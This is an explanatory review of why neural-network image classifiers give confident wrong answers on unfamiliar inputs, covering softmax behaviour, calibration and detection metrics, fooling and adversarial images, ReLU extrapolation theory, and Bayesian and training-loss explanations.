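# Why neural networks are confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and whether patterns people cannot see explain it

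## What an overconfident wrong prediction is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. The adjustable numbers in those steps, called weights, are set by training on pictures with known labels. A network outputs a probability along with its answer. High-probability answers are usually right for pictures like those in the training set, but often wrong for other pictures. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network classified the noise as digits with an average probability of 91%.

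An overconfident wrong prediction is a wrong answer to which the model assigns a high probability. It does harm because people and machines act on that probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a medical diagnosis model that classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should flag them for a human.

### From picture to probability

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, and the later layers hold features, which are quantities computed from the picture that serve as evidence for or against a class. One feature might respond to fur and another to wheels, though many match nothing that people have a word for. The final layer multiplies every feature by a weight, separately for each class, and adds up the products. This gives one raw score per class, the logit, which can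 be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to one. The class with the largest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

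Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and a picture produces the logits 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 152.1, so "cat" gets a confidence of 0.976. Doubling the logits to 10, 2 and 0 raises that confidence to 0.9996. The ranking of the classes is the same and there is no new evidence about the animal, but the implied chance of error drops from about 1 in 41 to about 1 in 2,600.

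Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that the overall size of the final features acts as such a multiplier in real networks. Engineers also apply one on purpose in temperature scaling, where they divide all logits by a single number, chosen on held-out data, to bring confidence closer to accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not change classification accuracy.

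The softmax also depends only on the differences between the logits, so logits of −95, −99 and −100 give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 1 and 0. The network, which has no output for "none of these", can therefore give "cat" a probability of 0.976 even when it has almost no evidence for a cat, as long as it has even less for a dog or a horse.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that low confidence reflects uncertainty about which of the listed classes fits an input, not about whether any of them fits. Part of their evidence comes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of these photographs show objects from several classes at once, and networks were markedly less confident on them than on other ImageNet photographs, although all of them came from the same source as the training data.

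### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. What counts as a wrong answer depends on the kind of input.

Some unfamiliar pictures show a known class in a new form, which researchers call covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system deployed at night, where the categories may be familiar but performance will probably suffer. The right answer is still among the classes the network can choose from, so "wrong" has its everyday meaning.

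Other pictures show an object that belongs to none of the known classes, such as a bicycle shown to a network that never learned the concept. This is called semantic shift, and Li and colleagues write that the network has "no hope of reaching a correct label". The best a plain classifier can do is spread its probability evenly across the classes, which for a ten-class softmax gives the minimum possible confidence of 0.1.

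Synthetic inputs such as noise have no right answer either. Noise is useful in experiments because it contains no object that a confident answer could be based on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and restoring the contrast.

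*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates several of these cases with an imaginary classifier that separates apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data still belongs to one of the two classes. A meerkat belongs to neither but is still an animal, while a house number has nothing to do with animals. Researchers often call inputs like the meerkat "near" OOD and inputs like the house number "far" OOD.

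Jaeger and colleagues also distinguish between whether the picture came from a different source and whether the network misclassified it, two questions that experiments tend to conflate. A classifier can label the unfamiliar ape correctly even though the picture is an outlier, and it can fail on a picture that isn't an outlier, for example by labelling an ordinary bear "ape". *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes the same distinction in how tests are designed. Tests for new classes treat every known object in a new form as in-distribution, whereas tests for failures do so only when the network classifies the object correctly.

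Researchers do not agree on what the term out-of-distribution (OOD) covers. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found no consensus on whether it includes covariate shift. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, said that even the founding works lacked a formal definition, and proposed one. Roughly, a source of data is out-of-distribution if some region holds nearly all of its probability and almost none of the training data's. They apply this definition to the picture and its label together and reserve the term for new classes. They therefore count a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution, because a network should still recognise it as a dog. The wider usage, which includes covariate shift, is more convenient for studying confident errors, because a network can be confidently wrong about the blurry dog too.

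### Putting numbers on overconfidence

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: if the network is well calibrated, 80 of them should be right. To measure the departure from this ideal, researchers sort n predictions into M bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions |B_m| in each bin:

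$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 54 of those are right, the gap in that bin is zero. If the other 40 have a confidence of 0.7 and only 20 are right, the gap in that bin is 0.2, and the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.2.

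A good score on familiar pictures is weak evidence of a good score on unfamiliar ones. When Guo and colleagues correct a network's confidence, they assume that the training and test data come from the same source. If pictures belong to none of the network's classes, every prediction is wrong, so accuracy is zero and the calibration error equals the average confidence. Hein and colleagues report this average and call it mean maximum confidence. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The network's mean maximum confidence was 0.949 on new CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers.

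The house numbers got lower confidence on average, though it was still high. To measure how well a user could tell the two sets of pictures apart by their confidence, researchers usually use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs that pass a confidence threshold against the share of unfamiliar ones that pass it, for every possible threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

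Suppose three familiar pictures get confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and three unfamiliar ones get 0.97, 0.60 and 0.50. The picture at 0.99 has a higher confidence than all three unfamiliar ones, and those at 0.95 and 0.80 are each higher than two. The familiar picture therefore has the higher confidence in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so if all six were squeezed into the range from 0.990 to 0.999 in the same order, it would still be 0.78, even though every unfamiliar picture would get at least 0.99. This is how the noise that Hendrycks and Gimpel showed to their digit network could receive an average confidence of 91% and still yield an AUROC of 0.90.

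The false positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a threshold set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. In an early use of the measure, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, reported a rate of 34.7% for plain softmax confidence, using a CIFAR-10 network and pictures from another photograph collection, Tiny-ImageNet. For the network that Hein and colleagues tested on house numbers, the AUROC was a respectable 0.850, but the false positive rate was 78.3%.

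Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, count the unfamiliar inputs as the positives. Their false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is therefore the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is the same either way. When familiar inputs are the positives, a false positive is not necessarily a confident prediction, because the threshold can be low. If one familiar picture in twenty gets a confidence below 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and an unfamiliar picture at 0.55 counts as a false positive even though 0.55 is not high confidence.

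All of these averages can look good even when the network makes a few very confident errors. Imagine 100 unfamiliar pictures, of which 95 get less confidence than any familiar picture and five get more than any familiar picture. The AUROC is 0.95, which Hendrycks and Gimpel label "excellent", though they warn that their scale is debatable. The false positive rate is only 5%. Yet any threshold that accepts even one familiar picture also accepts all five wrong answers. A few such errors also have little effect on calibration error. Ten wrong answers at 0.99 confidence among a thousand otherwise perfectly calibrated predictions raise it by at most about 0.01. A more informative measure here is the share of unfamiliar inputs above a fixed high confidence, such as the 95% that Hein and colleagues use in one of their experiments, but fewer studies report it.

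### Errors made to order

Confident errors can also be produced deliberately. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter the classifier's answer. A review for radiologists, *Convolutional neural networks*, reproduces the best-known case. A network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after noise too faint to see was added. The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who attribute the effect to many small changes adding up. In a model that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, changing each of n inputs by ε, always in the harmful direction, shifts the output by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 inputs, weights of about 0.01 and changes of 0.007, the shift is 10.5, more than enough to change which logit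 is largest in the cat example.

Adversarial training is the standard countermeasure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr]$$

Here x is a training picture, y is its label, θ is the network's weights, S is the set of permitted small changes, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse. The inner step searches for the change δ in S that increases the loss the most. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change. This trains the network to rely less on non-robust features, which predict the right class on normal data but can be reversed by a small change.

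Adversarial training is only a partial cure. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error rate on perturbed inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the remaining errors still had an average confidence of 81.4%. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks on CIFAR-10 and found accuracies of 27% to 64% under attack and a substantial loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

An ordinary unfamiliar picture is different because nobody computed it to mislead a particular network. Li and colleagues imagine a classifier of cats and dogs that confidently mislabels an airplane, and they suggest that the airplane may happen to contain features that distinguish cats from dogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead point to the exponential in the softmax, which turns minor additions to the logits into large changes in probability. Any explanation must also account for the many unfamiliar inputs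 that don't produce high confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often move towards a cautious constant as inputs become less familiar.

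## How confident classifiers are on unfamiliar inputs

Some researchers have searched for inputs that a network gets wrong with near-certainty. Others have measured a network's average confidence on unfamiliar inputs that weren't chosen to fool it. The searches produced the famous examples, but the averages are a better guide to how often a classifier in ordinary use will be confidently wrong.

### Images made or chosen to fool a network

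Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that people cannot recognize but that a network classifies with near-certainty. They used LeNet, a network trained on handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a network trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which stores, for each class, the picture that has received the highest probability so far. At each step it picks a stored picture, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. If the new picture gets a higher probability for any class than that class's stored picture, it replaces the stored one, whether or not it resembles the class.

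In one version, the program altered pixels independently, starting from noise, so the images looked like television static. In the other, a small evolving network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetric and repeating patterns. Both versions fooled the digit network quickly, with a median confidence of 99.99% after 200 generations. The ImageNet network was harder to fool. Static reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 of the thousand classes. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

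Many of the patterns contained features of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some copies of a repeated element, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that a picture can get a confident label with only the features that distinguish a class from the others, without the whole object. A person who knows the label can often see those features, so these patterns are poor evidence that imperceptible features cause the errors, and the static images are better evidence.

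Some of the pictures also got the same label from networks that had not been used to evolve them. A second network that differed from the first only in its random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the ImageNet pictures and 46.0% of the digit pictures. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for 6.1% of the ImageNet pictures and 27.3% of the digit pictures. The 27.3% figure is more informative, because many of the ImageNet pictures had not reached 99% confidence even on the first network. AlexNet, which has a different design from GoogLeNet, agreed with it on 20.7% of the pictures evolved for GoogLeNet, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes.

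Adding the fooling pictures to the ImageNet training set as an extra class lowered the median confidence that a new search could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. For digits, fifteen rounds of retraining this way made no difference.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues showed that unaltered photographs can have the same effect as evolved static. Their first collection, ImageNet-A, holds 7,500 photographs from 200 of the ImageNet classes. They downloaded pictures from photo-sharing sites and ran them through two ResNet-50 networks, a widely used design. They discarded a picture if either network classified it correctly in any of ten croppings or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then chose clear pictures by hand from the rest. One shows a dragonfly that a ResNet-50 labels "manhole cover" with 99% confidence.

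The graduate students who built ImageNet-A could classify about 90% of its images. Ordinary networks do at least that well on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right.

The second collection, ImageNet-O, holds 2,000 photographs of things outside the thousand standard classes. Hendrycks and colleagues kept pictures that a ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence. It labeled a picture of verdigris, the green coating on old copper, a "jigsaw puzzle" with 99% confidence. The researchers measured how well confidence separated these pictures from familiar ones using the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure related to the AUROC. Random guessing would score about 16.7%, and perfect separation would score 100%. AlexNet scored 15.4% and DenseNet-121 scored 16.1%, although neither was used to select the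 pictures.

So networks do make near-certain errors on clear photographs, and different networks share many of the weaknesses behind them. Searching or filtering for these errors doesn't show how common they are, because it finds them even when they are rare. The pictures in ImageNet-O came from a larger ImageNet collection of about 14 million, of which roughly 13 million lie outside the standard training set. One suitable picture in 6,000 would have been enough to fill it. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The filter left 8,925, a further step to vary the types of error left 1,452, and they chose 80 by hand. A network's accuracy on those 80 is therefore a very poor guide to its accuracy on the 81,413.

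Filtering also distorts comparisons between networks, because choosing pictures that a ResNet-50 gets wrong lowers ResNet-50's score in particular. AlexNet is older and much less accurate on ordinary photographs, yet its accuracy on ImageNet-A is 1.77%, close to ResNet-50's 2.17%. Later designs may score higher on this collection partly because they make different mistakes from ResNet-50.

### Unfamiliar inputs taken as they came

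Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their digit network on photographs as well as noise. They ran the same two tests on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. The photographs were black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures for the digit network and pictures of scenes for the two CIFAR networks. Nobody had chosen them for their effect on a network. The table shows the average confidence.

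| Network trained on | Its mistakes on familiar pictures | Unfamiliar photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 86% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 72% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66% | 56% | 77% |

These averages are far too high for inputs that belong to none of the classes. Familiar pictures still usually get higher confidence, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.99 across all the image tests.

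Both CIFAR networks were more confident in their mistakes on familiar pictures (first column) than in their answers on unfamiliar scenes, so whatever causes unearned confidence also affects inputs from the training distribution. The CIFAR-100 network was also more confident about noise (last column) than about real scenes. Familiar objects appearing in unfamiliar pictures can't explain that, because noise contains no fur, wheels or background.

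In the same measurements on text, confidence varied greatly with the kind of input. A classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative gave product reviews an average confidence of 62%, not far above the 50% minimum for two classes. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, gave words from blogs an average of 93%, with an AUROC of only 0.61. That high confidence isn't necessarily a fault, because blogs use the same parts of speech as newspapers and many of the confident labels may well have been right.

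In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on pictures of the same classes made harder to recognise. They used 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell and calibration got worse, meaning that confidence did not fall in step with accuracy.

They also tried several remedies, including temperature scaling, with the temperature set on undistorted pictures, and an ensemble. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. The next table gives the calibration error for the median distortion and the level that the worst quarter of distortions exceeded.

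| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped on both collections, but much of the benefit disappeared under strong distortion. On a separate task, predicting clicks on advertisements, it raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113 when Ovadia and colleagues scrambled part of the data. A single temperature chosen on familiar inputs evidently doesn't correct confidence properly on unfamiliar ones.

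Averaging the outputs of several networks lowers confidence only where the networks disagree or differ in confidence. If ten networks all gave the same wrong class 99%, their average would also be 99%. Since ensembles do reduce overconfidence, much of the excess confidence must vary from one network to the next. Size does not explain the gain, because doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong distortion. Ensembles did not remove the problem, however. In a test on DNA sequences, networks trained to recognize ten classes of bacteria received a mixture of those classes and sixty others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

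### Newer vision and image-text models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that more recent networks were instead underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which are photographs of everyday things. It compared three older ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer) with three designs from the early 2020s (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, which puts its average confidence at roughly 77%.

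For all six networks, confidence rose relative to accuracy as the pictures became harder. The older networks, already overconfident, became extremely so, while the newer ones started underconfident and became less so. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, the calibration error of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-A, the newer networks stayed about as well calibrated as on ordinary pictures, and ConvNeXt remained underconfident.

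Part of this improvement comes from the newer networks being underconfident on familiar pictures, which offsets some of their shift towards overconfidence on unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary pictures from 0.094 to 0.016, but it made the network's calibration worse on ImageNet-A by removing that underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues also found that the newer networks shifted less towards overconfidence.

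The advantage did not carry over when Hekler and colleagues retrained several of these networks on photographs of skin lesions. As they distorted the test pictures, calibration error again rose along with classification error, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They took this as a sign that the earlier robustness came from training, particularly on huge numbers of similar pictures, rather than from the networks' design. But the older Vision Transformer had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet before its final training, so more pictures alone can't fully explain the robustness. The newer networks differed from the older ones in several ways, and the study did not vary these separately.

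Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, came closer to isolating the effect of pretraining, which is general training on a large collection before a network learns a specific task. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms, and tested them on natural changes such as a new location, a different scanner or another staining method. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2. Those that started from foundation models were better calibrated on the changed pictures, whichever correction the researchers applied. After a separate comparison of model sizes, they attributed this to pretraining rather than greater size.

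Making a network larger, without other changes, has helped less. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, going from ResNet-50 to the much deeper ResNet-152 raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 6.05%, and the detection score on ImageNet-O from 16.2% to 18.0%. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on about ten times as many pictures helped more, raising the scores to 11.41% and 21.86%. However, some of that pretraining data overlaps with ImageNet-O, so the network had already seen some of the supposedly unfamiliar things. Pretraining may make a network more cautious about unfamiliar inputs, or it may just leave fewer inputs that are unfamiliar. The same doubt applies to much of the evidence for large models.

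Image-text models learn from pictures paired with written descriptions. They can then classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the candidate classes, without any training on the task itself. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model had an average accuracy of 74.3% and an average calibration error of 0.044 across ten specialised collections, including cars, pets and food. On the hardest collection, the model was right only 35.9% of the time, but its calibration error was still just 0.066. A model can therefore be wrong on most of its inputs without being badly overconfident, although every picture in these collections does belong to one of the candidate classes.

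The choice of calibration measure can also affect which model looks better. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) compared a Vision Transformer with a ResNet on a thousand ImageNet pictures, darkened or brightened by up to 50%. The transformer scored better at every brightness on one measure, but on the other, the better network changed with the brightness.

A network with low average error can still make individual errors at high confidence, and systems that automatically accept confident predictions let these errors through unnoticed. To help catch them, Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, built a detector that compares a picture's internal features with those of training pictures from the predicted class, and combined its score with softmax confidence. Across five networks and many kinds of changed picture, the combination ranked right answers above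 wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 cases. The gains were largest on natural changes, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions and settings. Some gains were small, however. In a comparison of two versions of the same network, AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points for one and 0.08 for the other. Modern networks evidently contain some information about their own errors that softmax confidence leaves out, but this detector recovers only a little of it.

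Language models need a different measure, because they can decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This rate reflects a choice between answering and declining, whereas softmax confidence is a probability attached to an answer that a classifier has to give. Suppose two language models each assign a probability of 0.3 to their best guess at a date. If one has learned to answer anyway and the other to decline, their hallucination rates will differ widely. A model that almost always declines could also be near-certain of its few wrong answers and still have a low rate.

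## How the output formula and the training loss produce confidence without evidence

The softmax turns moderate gaps between logits into near-certainty, so anything that widens the gaps raises confidence, whether or not the input contains evidence for a class. A network can widen them by extrapolating linearly far beyond its training data. The usual training loss also widens them, because it rewards larger logits even after the network classifies an example correctly.

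### Straight lines beyond the training data

Many image classifiers, including the ResNets, use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, between their layers. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. As long as no ReLU's input changes sign, the whole network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, and a chain of such steps is equivalent to a single one.

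For example, a network with one input x and two units might output 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). This output is flat below 0, rises with slope 2 between 0 and 1, and rises with slope 1 above 1. In a real network with many inputs, the pieces are flat-sided regions of the input space. N units allow at most 2^N patterns of on and off, so the number of regions is finite. Within each region, the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a table of weights with one row per class and a is a list of constants.

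Hein and colleagues used this structure to prove their theorem about inputs far from the data. For almost any input x, the point αx moves in a straight line away from the origin (the input in which every number is zero) as the scale factor α grows. The regions are convex, meaning that the segment between any two points in a region stays inside it, so the line cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.

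In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for that class. The constants stop mattering as α grows. The class k with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of every other class at a steady rate, and its probability becomes

$$p_k(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{\alpha (v_l-v_k)\cdot x \,+\, a_l-a_k}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 .$$

Every exponent in the sum tends to minus infinity, so the sum tends to zero. The proof requires the rows of V to differ, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly for the lead.

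With two classes and a logit gap of 0.5 times the scale factor, the confidence rises from 0.62 at scale 1 to 0.993 at scale 10 and 0.99995 at scale 20, although only the size of the input has changed. Temperature scaling only delays this rise. If an engineer divides the logits by 2, the confidence reaches 0.993 at scale 20 instead of scale 10. The winning class depends on the weights in the outermost region, which may contain no training examples.

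### How far is far enough

The theorem doesn't give a distance, so Hein and colleagues measured one. For each network, they drew 10,000 images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest factor, starting from 1, by which they had to multiply each image to bring the network's confidence to 99.9%. Then they clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1 and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

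| Network trained on | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 99.9% |

Scaling works as predicted, even on a CIFAR-10 network trained to give low confidence on noise, though the median scaling factor there was 45.3. But most of the scaled inputs are no longer valid images, because some of their values exceed 1. Scaling can bring confidence arbitrarily close to 1 only if the inputs have no upper limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. An image whose highest value is 0.8 can be scaled by a factor of at most 1.25 and stay within the valid range. In the two-class example, that would raise the confidence from 0.62 to 0.65.

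The clipped images are valid pictures, and networks were confident about nearly all of them. But clipping moves an input off the straight line, so the theorem no longer applies. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, clipping sets every value above 0.12 to 1. That is about 88% of the values in uniform noise, which leaves a mostly white picture with darker specks. The networks' confidence may come mainly from how they respond to nearly white pictures, with little contribution from linear growth along the original direction.

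The theorem applies more directly to inputs that can grow without limit, such as time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) studies networks that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a point in time. In its experiments, predictions reached their limiting distribution at practical time horizons, such as a few years beyond the observed time points.

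*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of such results, which concern ReLU networks. Vision Transformers, for example, use a smoother function in place of ReLU. They also rescale their final features to a standard size before computing the logits, so the logits can't grow indefinitely with the input. Vision Transformers can still be overconfident, but these results don't explain why.

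### Classifiers whose confidence falls with distance

The softmax alone does not force high confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues prove the opposite result for radial basis function networks, an older design that compares an input with stored training examples. Its logits are

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x-x_l\rVert^2},$$

where x_l is a training example, α_kl is its weight for class k, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades. Far from every example, all the terms shrink to zero. The logits become equal, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K.

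The proof also gives a distance. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example and A the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. Every probability is within ε of 1/K as soon as

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)} .$$

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 20, a distance of 2.32 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. These networks use the same softmax and training loss as the ReLU networks, so the difference must come from the function that produces the logits.

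Ordinary training settles on one set of weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) keeps the ReLU network but uses a Bayesian method, which averages predictions over a range of plausible weights. The paper applies this only to the last layer, using a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that is centred on the trained weights and wide in directions where changing them hardly affects the loss.

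For two classes, let m be the average logit gap and v its variance across the plausible weights. The confidence is then approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}v}}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Far out, m grows in proportion to the scale factor and v in proportion to its square. The numerator and denominator therefore grow at the same rate, and the confidence levels off. If the gap is again 0.5 times the scale factor and its standard deviation is equally large, the confidence at scale 10 is 0.82, down from 0.993, and it never exceeds 0.84. The treatment doesn't change which class the network predicts.

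Kristiadi and colleagues proved this for two classes and tested it on networks with more. On noise scaled by a factor of 2,000, the last-layer treatment lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, not far above the 10% minimum. Temperature scaling left it at 98.4%. But on the digit network, the last-layer treatment lowered average confidence only from 100% to 99.9%, and reaching 55.6% required a more elaborate treatment of all layers.

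The gains were smaller on ordinary unfamiliar pictures. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers dropped from 62.5% to 45.9%, but its confidence on familiar pictures also fell, from 97.1% to 92.8%. Correcting its confidence far from the training data did little to help it tell the two kinds of picture apart, as the AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. Noise was also a favourable test, because Kristiadi and colleagues had chosen the width of the Gaussian partly to lower confidence on noise images.

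Confidence that levels off below 1 can still be high, so this guarantee is also weak. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig added infinitely many ReLU features, placed further and further from the data. These features leave the average prediction unchanged but make the variance grow with the cube of the scale factor. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, and the confidence provably falls to 1/K.

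Combining a few ordinary networks gives no such guarantee. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several common measures of uncertainty computed from multiple ReLU networks also settle at fixed values far from the data, so they stop changing as inputs become more unfamiliar.

### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

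$$L=-\log p_y .$$

In the earlier example, a picture of a cat produced the logits 5, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, which give a loss of 0.025. Doubling the logits lowers the loss to 0.0004, although the answer was already right. The loss never reaches zero while the logits are finite, so scaling them up further always lowers it slightly. Once a network classifies every training picture correctly, it can reduce the loss on all of them by multiplying its final-layer weights by a number greater than 1, without learning anything new about the pictures.

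When a network misclassifies a training picture, larger logits raise the loss instead. If the same picture actually showed a dog, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 4.0 to 8.0. Training therefore penalizes excessive confidence in a network that still gets many training pictures wrong. Once a network has learned them almost perfectly, little limits its confidence except weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Hein and colleagues used weight decay in all their networks, and the CIFAR-10 network was still overconfident on house numbers.

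Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, tracked this growth in a network trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the norm of the logits, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. During training, the average norm rose to 12.80 for CIFAR-10 pictures and to 10.91 for pictures of house numbers, which the network never trained on. The logits for house numbers grew because the weights that training enlarged for familiar pictures also processed the unfamiliar ones.

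A weak resemblance to one class is enough for high confidence. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured a median confidence above 0.99999 on ordinary test pictures for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The median gap between the two largest logits was 14.4. An unfamiliar picture that produced half that gap would still get a confidence of at least 0.993, even if all nine other classes tied for second place. With a quarter of the gap, it would get at least 0.80.

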